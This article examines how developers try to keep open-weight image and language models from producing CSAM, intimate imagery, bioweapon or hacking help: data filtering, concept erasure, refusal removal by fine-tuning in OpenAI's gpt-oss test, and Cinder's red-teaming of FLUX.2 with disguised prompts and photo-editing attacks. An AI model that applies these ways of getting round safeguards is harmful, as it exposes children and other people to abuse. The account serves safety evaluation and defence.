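ROOST, which makes free safety software, also warns that precision can look very different on real traffic than on a test set. This is because the material is so rare. LAION's 2,236 links are about one in 2.6 million. On LAION-5B, a classifier with 90% recall that wrongly flags only one innocent picture in a thousand would find about 2,000 of the abuse images and flag 5.85 million others, so about one flag in 2,900 would be right. No team could review them all, but a developer cleaning training data can discard every flagged picture unseen and lose only 0.1% of the dataset. Recall should therefore matter much more than precision at this stage, until false alarms start to damage the model.

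Hash matching and classifiers work best together. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes using both, along with a language model, to keep sexual content involving adults or minors out of its training data. Black Forest Labs also filtered the data for its open-weight model FLUX.2. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists an IWF hash-matching service that small companies can use with little technical expertise.

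### Stable Diffusion 2 and its nudity filter

False alarms from a training-data filter damaged Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022, a year before Thiel's audit. The data for earlier versions had included adult material. For 2.0, the company discarded every picture with a LAION unsafe score above 0.1, a very cautious threshold.

Many users complained angrily that the new model drew people badly, no longer produced nudity, and responded less to the names of artists and celebrities. The weaker response to names had little to do with the filter, since Stability AI had also switched to a different text encoder. The company partly accepted the complaint about drawing people, saying the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training set. A nudity classifier that discards anything even slightly doubtful will also discard many beach photographs and portraits.

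In December, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it made by training the 2.0 model further on data with the filter threshold raised to 0.98. LAION later found that the great majority of the abuse images it matched scored above 0.99, so even this looser filter would have excluded most of them. The change also let back in the beach photographs and much lawful nudity.

Researchers later got sexually explicit pictures out of the Stable Diffusion 2.x models despite the filtering, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Users who disliked the new models could keep using the old ones, and at the time of his audit, Thiel still considered Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular model for making explicit images.

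### The composition problem

Removing CSAM from the training data is necessary but may not be enough, because image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained on family photographs and lawful adult pornography may be able to combine the two, even if its training set contained no abuse images. Two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

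A developer could also remove all people from the training data. OpenAI trained a version of GLIDE this way, and its researchers could not get the model to draw a person, which made it safe but not very useful. Stability AI tried removing nudity. Creţu and colleagues chose to test removing children, partly because "a person under eighteen" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

They first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in captioned pictures, including face-based age estimates, keyword lists, and models that answer questions about an image. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures with children, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without them, partly because it searched captions for strings of letters and so matched "brat" in "celebration". They then used it to filter two public datasets. Labelling the larger one took eight high-end graphics chips nine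 days.

The team then trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset. Testing them for CSAM would have been illegal, so the team used images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in, since these also require a model to combine two things. Paid raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses. If a fraction $r$ of attempts succeeds, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$. The researchers measured difficulty as the smallest $n$ for which this chance reaches 95%. With $r = 0.23$, that takes 12 attempts.

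| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share removed by the filter | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Pictures of children left (estimate) | at least 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with hand-written prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed with automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 |

Filtering made the task harder, and the children in the pictures looked six to eight years older, but a dozen attempts take only a few minutes. Commercial developers train on billions of pictures, so a filter with the same recall would leave millions of pictures of children in the data. Creţu and colleagues expect those models to be easier to misuse.

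The filter also affected ordinary pictures. When asked for a mother, the filtered models drew older women. The model trained on LAION-Face had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and for "woman" or "mother" it more often produced something like a painting instead of a photograph. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others. A standard measure of image quality mostly showed no significant change, so a developer who relied on it could easily miss these problems. OpenAI's filters for sexual and violent images similarly made women scarcer in the data for DALL-E 2.

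The experiment was limited because it used glasses as a rough substitute for sexual content and models that were small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues also tested the filter alone, whereas a hosted service would combine it with other safeguards. A filter that raises the number of attempts needed could be quite useful there.

Filtering is much less useful for open weights. After a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered CC3M model needed only one more attempt than the unfiltered one, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers adapted the models to reproduce one particular child.

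A further test on a harmless subject showed that better detectors would not change this. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out before Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, so its training data was in effect perfectly filtered to exclude the character. The researchers found no prompt that made the model draw Sprigatito. After they fine-tuned it on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 attempts showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence for an open-weight model should make successful fine-tuning about as much work as training a model from scratch, but fine-tuning their filtered models took 16 minutes on one graphics chip.

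## Removing an ability before release: concept erasure and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer who filters training data must decide what to leave out before training, and changing that decision means training again. Concept erasure avoids this by altering a trained image model so that it no longer generates chosen content, such as guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style. If the change lasted, a developer could publish the weights of a capable model without its most dangerous abilities.

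### How concept erasure works

In one common approach, the developer makes two copies of the model, leaves the first alone and trains the second. Both copies receive the same noisy picture. The unchanged copy estimates the noise twice, once with the unwanted concept as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates is roughly what the concept contributes. Training then moves the second copy's estimate for the concept towards one without that contribution. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use an objective of this form:

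$$L = \left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \Big( \epsilon_0(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \lambda \left[ \epsilon_0(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, t, \varnothing) \right] \Big) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the unchanged copy, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the copy in training, $c$ is the concept and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. If $\lambda$ were zero, the trained copy would learn to treat the word "gun" like the empty prompt. Li and colleagues set it above zero, which pushes the model beyond the empty-prompt estimate, further away from guns. Suppose that for one number in the compressed picture, the unchanged copy estimates 5 with the concept and 3 without it. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is 1.

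Other methods weaken the connection between a word and the picture inside the model, or calculate the new weights directly without a training run.

Testers check whether the concept is gone by asking for it in plain words, then using software to search for unusual prompts that bring it back, and counting how often it appears. They also check whether the model still draws everything else by generating ordinary scenes from a public set of captions and computing two scores. FID measures how far the statistics of the generated pictures are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well each picture fits its caption, so higher is better.

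Li and colleagues compared seven erasure methods. The FID scores ranged from 32.1 to 35.9 and the CLIP scores from 0.302 to 0.312, so by these measures the choice of method makes little difference to ordinary pictures. But an average over thousands of scenes can hide damage to pictures of things close to the erased concept. When Li and colleagues erased nudity, they counted exposed armpits and bellies as failures, so a model that scores very well may have trouble drawing people at a swimming pool.

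### Whether erased concepts stay erased

Several papers in 2025 had already warned that later fine-tuning can weaken or reverse erasure. To measure this, Li and colleagues erased the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog, as an owner might to make portraits of a pet. They tested three common fine-tuning methods. The table gives the share of attempts that produced an image of a gun before fine-tuning and the highest share after any of the three.

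| Erasure method | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after | Optimised prompts, before | Optimised prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (2023) | 2% | 24% | 20% | 60% |
| UCE (2024) | 8% | 14% | 36% | 56% |
| Co-Erasing (2025) | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign (2025) | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE (2026) | 0% | 6% | 10% | 22% |

The pattern had exceptions. A second kind of prompt search sometimes found guns less often after fine-tuning than before. ResAlign, designed to survive fine-tuning, weakened with only one of the three methods when the testers used optimised prompts. Still, for every method in the table, some guns reappeared after training on images of a dog.

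Li and colleagues based their method, SHACE, on their explanation of why erased concepts return. Image models contain many attention heads, components that relate the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. Some heads barely change when a user fine-tunes the model. If erasure has altered these heads, fine-tuning tends to pull their output back towards what it was in the original model, and the concept returns. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads untouched and makes its changes elsewhere.

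The researchers also ran their method without protecting those heads. At first this version looked better than SHACE, with no guns on plain requests and 4% with optimised prompts, so a developer who tested only the finished checkpoint would have preferred it. After the dog pictures, the rates rose to 34% and 44%.

Training on a dog is also an easy test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method of this type, including theirs, offers a general guarantee that someone can't deliberately train the concept back in. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, all from 2022. Newer models might behave differently, but there is little reason to expect them to resist a determined user. Erasure is more useful in a hosted model. In an open-weight model, it mainly stops people from generating or restoring the concept by accident.

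### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Since erasure comes so late, a developer might do better to keep the material out of training. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model that can work as an agent on long programming tasks. In its announcement, Moonshot describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

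During the extra training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

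Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, and gave each model three attempts to break into each program. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the company put the weights on Hugging Face in early November.

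Few developers publish a comparison like this. Without it, outsiders would have seen only a jump from 33% to 81% and could not have told whether the removal had any effect. Leaving out the security material had a small effect, cutting the 57-point gain that the extra training would have produced by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the remaining gain presumably came from the model's improved programming ability. Maier describes cuts only to the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro probably also kept whatever security knowledge K3 already had.

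The cut doubled the failure rate over three attempts, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can try more than three times. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would solve about 89% of the tasks in four attempts and 94% in five. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less, but an attacker who runs the model at home can make hundreds.

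The comparison also doesn't measure how long the reduction in ability would last. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on security material, much of which is public because defenders need it. Moonshot's 90.5% figure gives a rough idea of what such training could restore, though Moonshot's version had the material throughout the extra training, whereas an attacker would have to add it afterwards.

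Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and it said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. The released K3.1 Pro did not beat that score, though the original version would have. Moonshot also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

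Later testing supports the claim about closed models, but it also shows how capable the released model is. In July 2026, a British and American study gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

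The institute estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. Moonshot therefore seems to have kept its promise not to overtake closed models. But because the promise is relative to closed models, it lets Moonshot release open models with more hacking ability whenever closed ones improve.

### Deep Ignorance: filtering from the start

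Developers can keep an ability out of a language model much more durably by removing the relevant text before the first stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text and, for others, removed documents about dual-use biology, which has peaceful uses but could also help someone make a biological weapon.

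Their filter first looked for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained too few of these to need further checks. A small classifier could then read the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search had caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

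The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, to measure what the models knew. Its questions cover fairly harmless facts that are close to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Outside biology, the researchers found no net loss of ability.

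They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or about 17 hours on two high-end graphics chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those later safeguards, much as the dog pictures undid concept erasure, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

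O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Someone who can run a hundred can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get, since the WMDP tests and text collections cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would need more expertise. They did not test how well a smaller or cheaper collection would work, so the $200,000 figure is only a rough guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

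The filtered models could still answer well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. This weakness may matter less where the passage is easy to find, because a person who can find it could read it themselves.

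The result is less certain to hold for the most capable models. The researchers trained theirs only until the unfiltered version could answer about half the original WMDP-Bio questions. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from general biology, or be able to search for them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to decide whether it was safe enough to publish. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

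In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues took the role of an attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning it kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking exercises.

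OpenAI mainly compared the two versions with o3, a closed model it had already rated below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. Even after extra training for the task, it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model. The hacking version did worse than o3. OpenAI concluded that neither version reached High and that the release would add little to what open models could already do.

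The comparison with other open models was, if anything, unfavourable to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the others.

They also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability, to see the effect of removing data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but not in o4-mini's. After both models had the same training to stop refusing, they did about equally well in biology, so the halving seems to have had little effect. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways too, but the result fits well with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant documents. If a developer removes only half, a fact that appeared in many documents will still appear in plenty of them.

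Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks of the gpt-oss release and presented no comparable evaluations. They also count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed. OpenAI had assumed in its test that people would remove them, so these versions don't show that it was wrong.

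A more serious criticism, from Petropoulos and colleagues, is that OpenAI compared its model with a changing baseline, under its own rules and without outside oversight. OpenAI and Moonshot were both partly reassured that other open models were about as capable. But each published model becomes part of the comparison for the next, so small increases in risk can add up unless somebody also sets a fixed limit. Unlike Moonshot's promise to stay behind closed models, OpenAI's High threshold is such a limit, at least in principle.

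### Which abilities a developer can leave out

Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues proposed this after comparing their results with two other 2025 studies, which had filtered out toxic and other harmful text. Some attacks worked better on the models from those studies than on unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because toxicity, or a willingness to help with a harmful request, is a tendency that needs no precise information. A model can develop that tendency without the filtered documents, but it cannot easily learn the details of a laboratory technique without them.

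Hacking takes both knowledge and skill. A model may need to know about a particular kind of flaw, but it also has to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about what is wrong and test it. Programmers want the same skills when they ask a model to fix a bug. Moonshot could remove the security training and still sell a strong programming assistant. Removing much more of the hacking ability would probably have made the model worse at programming.

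Nudity creates a similar overlap for image models. Stability AI's nudity filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Visual abilities are also much easier to restore. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted training on hundreds of millions of tokens of biology, a large subject with many separate facts, but Creţu and colleagues needed only 200 pictures to teach Stable Diffusion a Pokémon character it had not been trained on. An abuser who wants sexual images can collect that many lawful pictures of adults in an afternoon.

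The developer of an open-weight language model has good reason to filter dangerous biology thoroughly out of the training data. With an open-weight image model, filtering and erasure can reduce accidental output and stop casual users, but the decision to publish should depend on what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI could test gpt-oss this way because it could measure dangerous knowledge with fairly harmless questions. The developer of an image model often has no lawful way to test as directly whether the model can generate child sexual abuse material.

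## FLUX.2: outside testing before an open release

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, had its FLUX.2 image models tested for both child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) before it published their weights. Its chief executive, Robin Rombach, helped lead the work on Stable Diffusion. The company released five open-weight FLUX.2 models between November 2025 and January 2026, and before each release an outside firm, Cinder, tried to make the model produce abusive images. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the whole process, from the training data to monitoring after release. No other developer of an open image model seems to have published as much about its vetting.

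The largest of the five models, FLUX.2 [dev], came out on 25 November 2025. According to the launch announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), the FLUX.2 models can generate and edit pictures and accept up to ten reference pictures at once. The four [klein] models followed on 15 January 2026, according to the University of Florida's *FLUX.2 [klein]*. Black Forest Labs made them by distillation, training small models to imitate a larger one. Two of them also need fewer denoising steps, so they work faster. The other two, called Base, are meant for fine-tuning.

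| Model | Weights | Licence | Filters or human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 32 billion | Non-commercial | Required |
| [klein] 9B and 9B Base | 9 billion | Non-commercial | Required |
| [klein] 4B and 4B Base | 4 billion | Apache 2.0 | Encouraged |

### Filtering and safety fine-tuning

Before training, Black Forest Labs removed known CSAM and several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from its data. It worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, which it had joined in March 2025, to remove the CSAM. Membership gave it access to a list of more than 2.7 million hashes of known abuse images, according to the IWF (2025). The company also removed lawful pornography because a user might draw directly on what the model had learned from it, or might combine lawful elements into an unlawful picture. Creţu and colleagues had tested the opposite approach to the second problem,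 removing children from the training data and leaving the adults.

Outsiders can't check how well the filtering worked. The company has described the kinds of material it removed, but its accounts of FLUX.2 don't give the filtering thresholds, the error rates or the share of pictures removed. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records that its reviewers found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev]. Stability AI was more open in 2022, when it published the threshold of its nudity filter and trained on a public index that Thiel could later audit.

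European law has done little to change this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The form for the summary asks how they removed illegal content and gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples. In its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for FLUX 3, its next model family, Black Forest Labs answered that it uses "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering", and referred readers to its *Responsible AI Development Policy* (2025). That policy adds little beyond saying that the company works with the IWF and uses its own technology to find unsafe content.

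After the main training, the company fine-tuned the models several times to suppress abusive output. Concept erasure has a similar aim, but this training also had to cover edits, where a user uploads an ordinary photograph of someone and asks the model to sexualise it.

### How Cinder tested the models

Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints. This let Black Forest Labs see how the models behaved before, during and after fine-tuning and distillation, either of which can weaken a safeguard that worked earlier. The process went roughly like this:

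1. Cinder attacked a checkpoint in three ways: with text alone, with text and one uploaded picture, and with text and several pictures.
2. People looked at the results and labelled the violations. They also noted how the model had avoided a violation, for example by ignoring the request, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it.
3. Black Forest Labs used these findings in another round of safety fine-tuning.
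4. Cinder tested the checkpoint that the company proposed to release, and ran the same evaluation on leading open models from other firms.
5. Black Forest Labs decided whether to release the model, and under what licence.

The text attacks ranged from plain requests to disguised wording and combinations of individually harmless details. In the editing attacks, testers tried to undress people, make them look younger, or merge several people or pictures into an abusive scene.

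To identify potential NCII, labellers checked, among other things, whether the person was undressed and whether anyone could still identify them from the prompt, the uploaded picture or general knowledge. For potential CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity anywhere in the picture, and other sexual or abusive features.

On the model card for FLUX.2 [dev], Black Forest Labs reports using about 2,800 prompts in the final test, including the comparison with other models. Its later figures for all five models come from about 3,800 prompts. The company does not say how many of these were used to test each model, or how many concerned children. Those counts matter because a low violation rate is much weaker evidence after 50 attempts than after 3,000.

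Black Forest Labs reports that its safety fine-tuning reduced violations by 77 to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints, leaving 2 to 23% of them. The small [klein] models had the fewest violations. All five produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, including models that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance developed or funded.

The tenfold figure may overstate FLUX.2's advantage. Black Forest Labs had trained its models in response to Cinder's earlier findings, and Cinder then tested them for the same kinds of abuse. The rival developers had no such preparation. Some of the difference could come from preparing for this particular tester, unless Cinder used substantially new attacks for the final test, which the company doesn't address. The comparison was also uneven because models that can both generate and edit images faced both kinds of attack, while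 the others faced only one.

### Testing for pictures that are illegal to make

Black Forest Labs' accounts of the test do not explain how Cinder dealt with the legal problem of testing for CSAM. The United States bans even the attempt to generate it, and the company, which is based in Freiburg, also has an office in San Francisco. If an attack succeeds, the tester has made an illegal picture, and a human labeller then has to look at it.

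Testers could avoid some of the problem by measuring the parts separately. For example, they could check whether a model will make a clothed adult look younger, and then whether it will undress an adult who has agreed to the test. Neither result would directly show what the model does when asked for both. Creţu and colleagues used a more distant substitute, testing for children wearing glasses.

Another possibility is that many of the pictures labelled as potential CSAM were not illegal. A labeller who counts any suggestive feature will flag more than a court would. However, Black Forest Labs describes its labels as consistent with legal definitions, so this can't be the whole answer. The company also reports to the IWF and NCMEC, but reporting is different from having permission to generate the material. The United Kingdom's law on testing image models deals with that permission.

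If Cinder used substitutes, the low violation rate for CSAM is partly inferred. Direct attempts would make the rate better evidence, but other developers would need to know how Cinder stayed within the law before they could copy the test.

### What ten times fewer means

Black Forest Labs published violation rates only relative to the worst model in the test, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can see that FLUX.2 did much better but can't tell how often it failed.

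Suppose Hunyuan Image 3.0 produced violations in 50% of attempts and a FLUX.2 model in a tenth as many, or 5%. Using the formula from Creţu and colleagues, and assuming every attempt has the same independent chance, an abuser would need 59 attempts on the FLUX.2 model for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the rates were 5% and 0.5%, the abuser would need 598. The published comparison would be the same in both cases. Since the [klein] models can make a picture in less than a second on suitable hardware, 59 attempts might take about a minute and 598 about ten minutes. Real abusers would also reuse prompts that work, so the average rate probably understates how often a persistent abuser would succeed.

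The published rates also combine NCII with CSAM, and text attacks with editing attacks. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model that resists nearly all text prompts still fails fairly often when someone uploads a photograph of a classmate.

Comparing models still makes sense because the company wanted to estimate marginal risk. Anyone who wants abusive images can already download Hunyuan Image 3.0. If FLUX.2 is much harder to misuse, releasing it should add little to what that person can already do.

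Comparing violation rates works best if the models differ only in how often they comply. But an abuser may prefer a model that rarely complies but produces a convincing likeness to one that often complies but gets the face wrong. Black Forest Labs partly acknowledges this by showing each model's Elo rating, a score for general performance based on comparisons between models, next to its violation rate. A low violation rate is weaker evidence of low marginal risk when the model is more capable, and the company called FLUX.2 [dev] the most powerful open-weight image model available at its launch.

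The choice of baseline also matters, because people who make abusive images often use older models modified for the purpose. Compared with those models, an unmodified FLUX.2 probably adds very little. The test did not cover a modified FLUX.2, which might add a good deal.

### The release decision and the licences

After the final tests of [dev], Black Forest Labs approved both the open release and a hosted model, FLUX.2 [pro]. It approved the [klein] models in the same way a few weeks later. The tests clearly affected the models, because the company used the findings for further training, but it is less clear that a bad result would have stopped a release. The company has explained why it approved the releases but has not said what violation rate would have led it to withhold one. OpenAI had at least set its High threshold before it tested gpt-oss.

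In November, Black Forest Labs announced that it would release [klein] under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. By January, it had put the 4B models under Apache 2.0 and the 9B models under its own non-commercial licence. In its account, the company doesn't say whether safety was a reason. It sells commercial licences, so it had a financial reason to keep better models under stricter terms.

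Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* prohibits users from generating CSAM or NCII and from circumventing protections. Users must either filter the model's output or review it for unlawful content before they share it. Permission ends automatically if they break the terms, and the same restrictions apply to modified versions. This gives the company a legal basis for acting against, say, a website that offers to undress people with [klein] 9B. It does very little about a man using the model alone at home, because nobody would know he had broken the ban on generating these images. The licence also doesn't specify who must do the review, so he could do it himself, and he doesn't have to do it at all if he never shares the images.

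The 4B models have weaker terms. Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists NCII and the exploitation of minors as uses the company does not allow. But the list ends by stating that nothing on the card restricts or changes the licence, which is Apache 2.0 and contains no such bans. The company encourages filters but does not require them. Its general *Usage Policy* (2026) forbids sexual depictions of real people without documented consent and, by its own terms, covers every FLUX model and modified version, but it is not obvious how that fits with the card.

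So the models the company expects most people to run at home have the fewest contractual limits. That is defensible if the [klein] models are as resistant as Cinder found, because safeguards in the weights still work on a home computer, where a licence has little effect. But it means the safety of these models depends almost entirely on their safety fine-tuning.

Black Forest Labs supplies filters to businesses that run FLUX.2 [dev] and may contact known users at random to check that they use filters or human review. It reports that further tests by Cinder suggested ordinary moderation could remove nearly all the remaining violations. On its hosted service, the company combines its own filters with others from Hive and Microsoft, and attaches signed metadata that identifies pictures as AI-generated.

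After release, the company looks for patterns of abuse, sends takedown requests and can ban users of its hosted service, but it can see only a small part of what people do with the weights. At one point Hugging Face counted more than 220,000 downloads in a month for FLUX.2 [dev], and about as many for [klein] 4B Base. To download [dev] from the company's page, people must log in, share their contact details and accept the terms, but the licence lets them pass copies on.

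### What other testers found, and what rivals disclose

Cinder, an outside firm, ran the tests, but Black Forest Labs gave it instructions and wrote the public account. The company also hired a second firm, Alice, which says it manually red-teamed FLUX models for child safety, NCII and inappropriate deepfakes. Alice is describing work it did for a client, so its account is not independent evidence either.

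A team at Alibaba has since tested one of the FLUX.2 models, apparently without help from Black Forest Labs. In *InGuard* (2026), the team compared five open models on text prompts for pornography and had an AI model judge the pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures the judge flagged as pornographic.

| Prompt set | Z-Image-Turbo (Alibaba) | Qwen-Image-2512 (Alibaba) | HunyuanImage-2.1 (Tencent) | FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base | InternVL-U |
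|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.0 | 44.8 | 60.3 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 11.2 | 2.7 | 25.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| I2P | 16.5 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| T2ISafety | 16.0 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| Six-CD | 46.3 | 26.1 | 55.3 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| RevGen | 64.1 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 30.5 | 47.1 |

FLUX.2 had the lowest rate on five of the six sets. This supports the ranking that Black Forest Labs published, especially since the testers work for a competitor whose own models did worse. The results give less support for the size of the gap, because only one of the 24 comparisons between FLUX.2 and another model shows more than a tenfold difference.

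The absolute rates are also higher than the company's account might lead a reader to expect. For the RevGen test set, the Alibaba team had an AI model look at real pictures and write prompts that would recreate them. FLUX.2 produced pornography for 30.5% of RevGen's pornographic prompts, with no special attack. On Ring-A-Bell, whose creators had optimised the prompts against early versions of Stable Diffusion, it did so more than half the time and was worse than three of the other four models. Evidently, FLUX.2 could still draw nudity after the company had filtered it out of the training data and fine-tuned the model for safety.

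None of this refutes Cinder's result. Pornography showing invented adults is lawful in many places, and Black Forest Labs was trying to prevent something narrower. A model might draw an invented nude woman and still refuse to undress a real one. The Alibaba team tested only one of the five models, used no uploaded pictures and relied on an AI judge. Still, both tests suggest that somebody independent should next run Cinder's kinds of attack and publish the absolute rates.

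*InGuard* also describes safeguards that work during image generation. They check the prompt, steer risky requests towards a safe picture and stop generation if a problem appears. With them, the five models reached safety rates of 97.9 to 98.8% on RevGen. This fits the claim that moderation can catch most of the unsafe images a model would otherwise produce, at least when the operator keeps the safeguards on.

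Other developers have published much less about checks before release. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, includes an audit of public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. The auditors looked for any reported evaluation concerning children, explicit sexual content or CSAM. They found none in Alibaba's card for Z-Image or Google's card for Imagen 4. Midjourney and Grok Imagine had no public card. Among the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora video models had sections devoted to child safety and CSAM.

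The auditors caution that a developer may take precautions without documenting them. Alibaba clearly does some safety work, since its researchers published the failure rates in the table above, including those for Alibaba's own models. But they published them after release, and the figures do not show what anybody checked beforehand. The comparative results for Tencent's image models come from two competitors, Alibaba and Black Forest Labs. Those for ByteDance's models come from Black Forest Labs, which has an obvious interest in the outcome.

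### The versions that Cinder did not test

Cinder tested only unmodified FLUX.2 models, which is the largest gap in the vetting. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure how the safeguards hold up when someone fine-tunes a model or adds an adapter. It expects its safeguards to make such changes harder than with other models, requiring more expertise, data and computing power. That prediction may be right, but earlier experiments with concept erasure give little reason for confidence in it.

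On the card for [klein] 4B Base, Black Forest Labs also recommends the model for fine-tuning and for training adapters. Since fine-tuning is an expected use of both Base models, users could reasonably expect the company to have tested how the models behave after it. Black Forest Labs is not the only developer to release a model without such a test. Among leading open-weight models, Casper and colleagues knew of only one, gpt-oss, that was tested this way before release.

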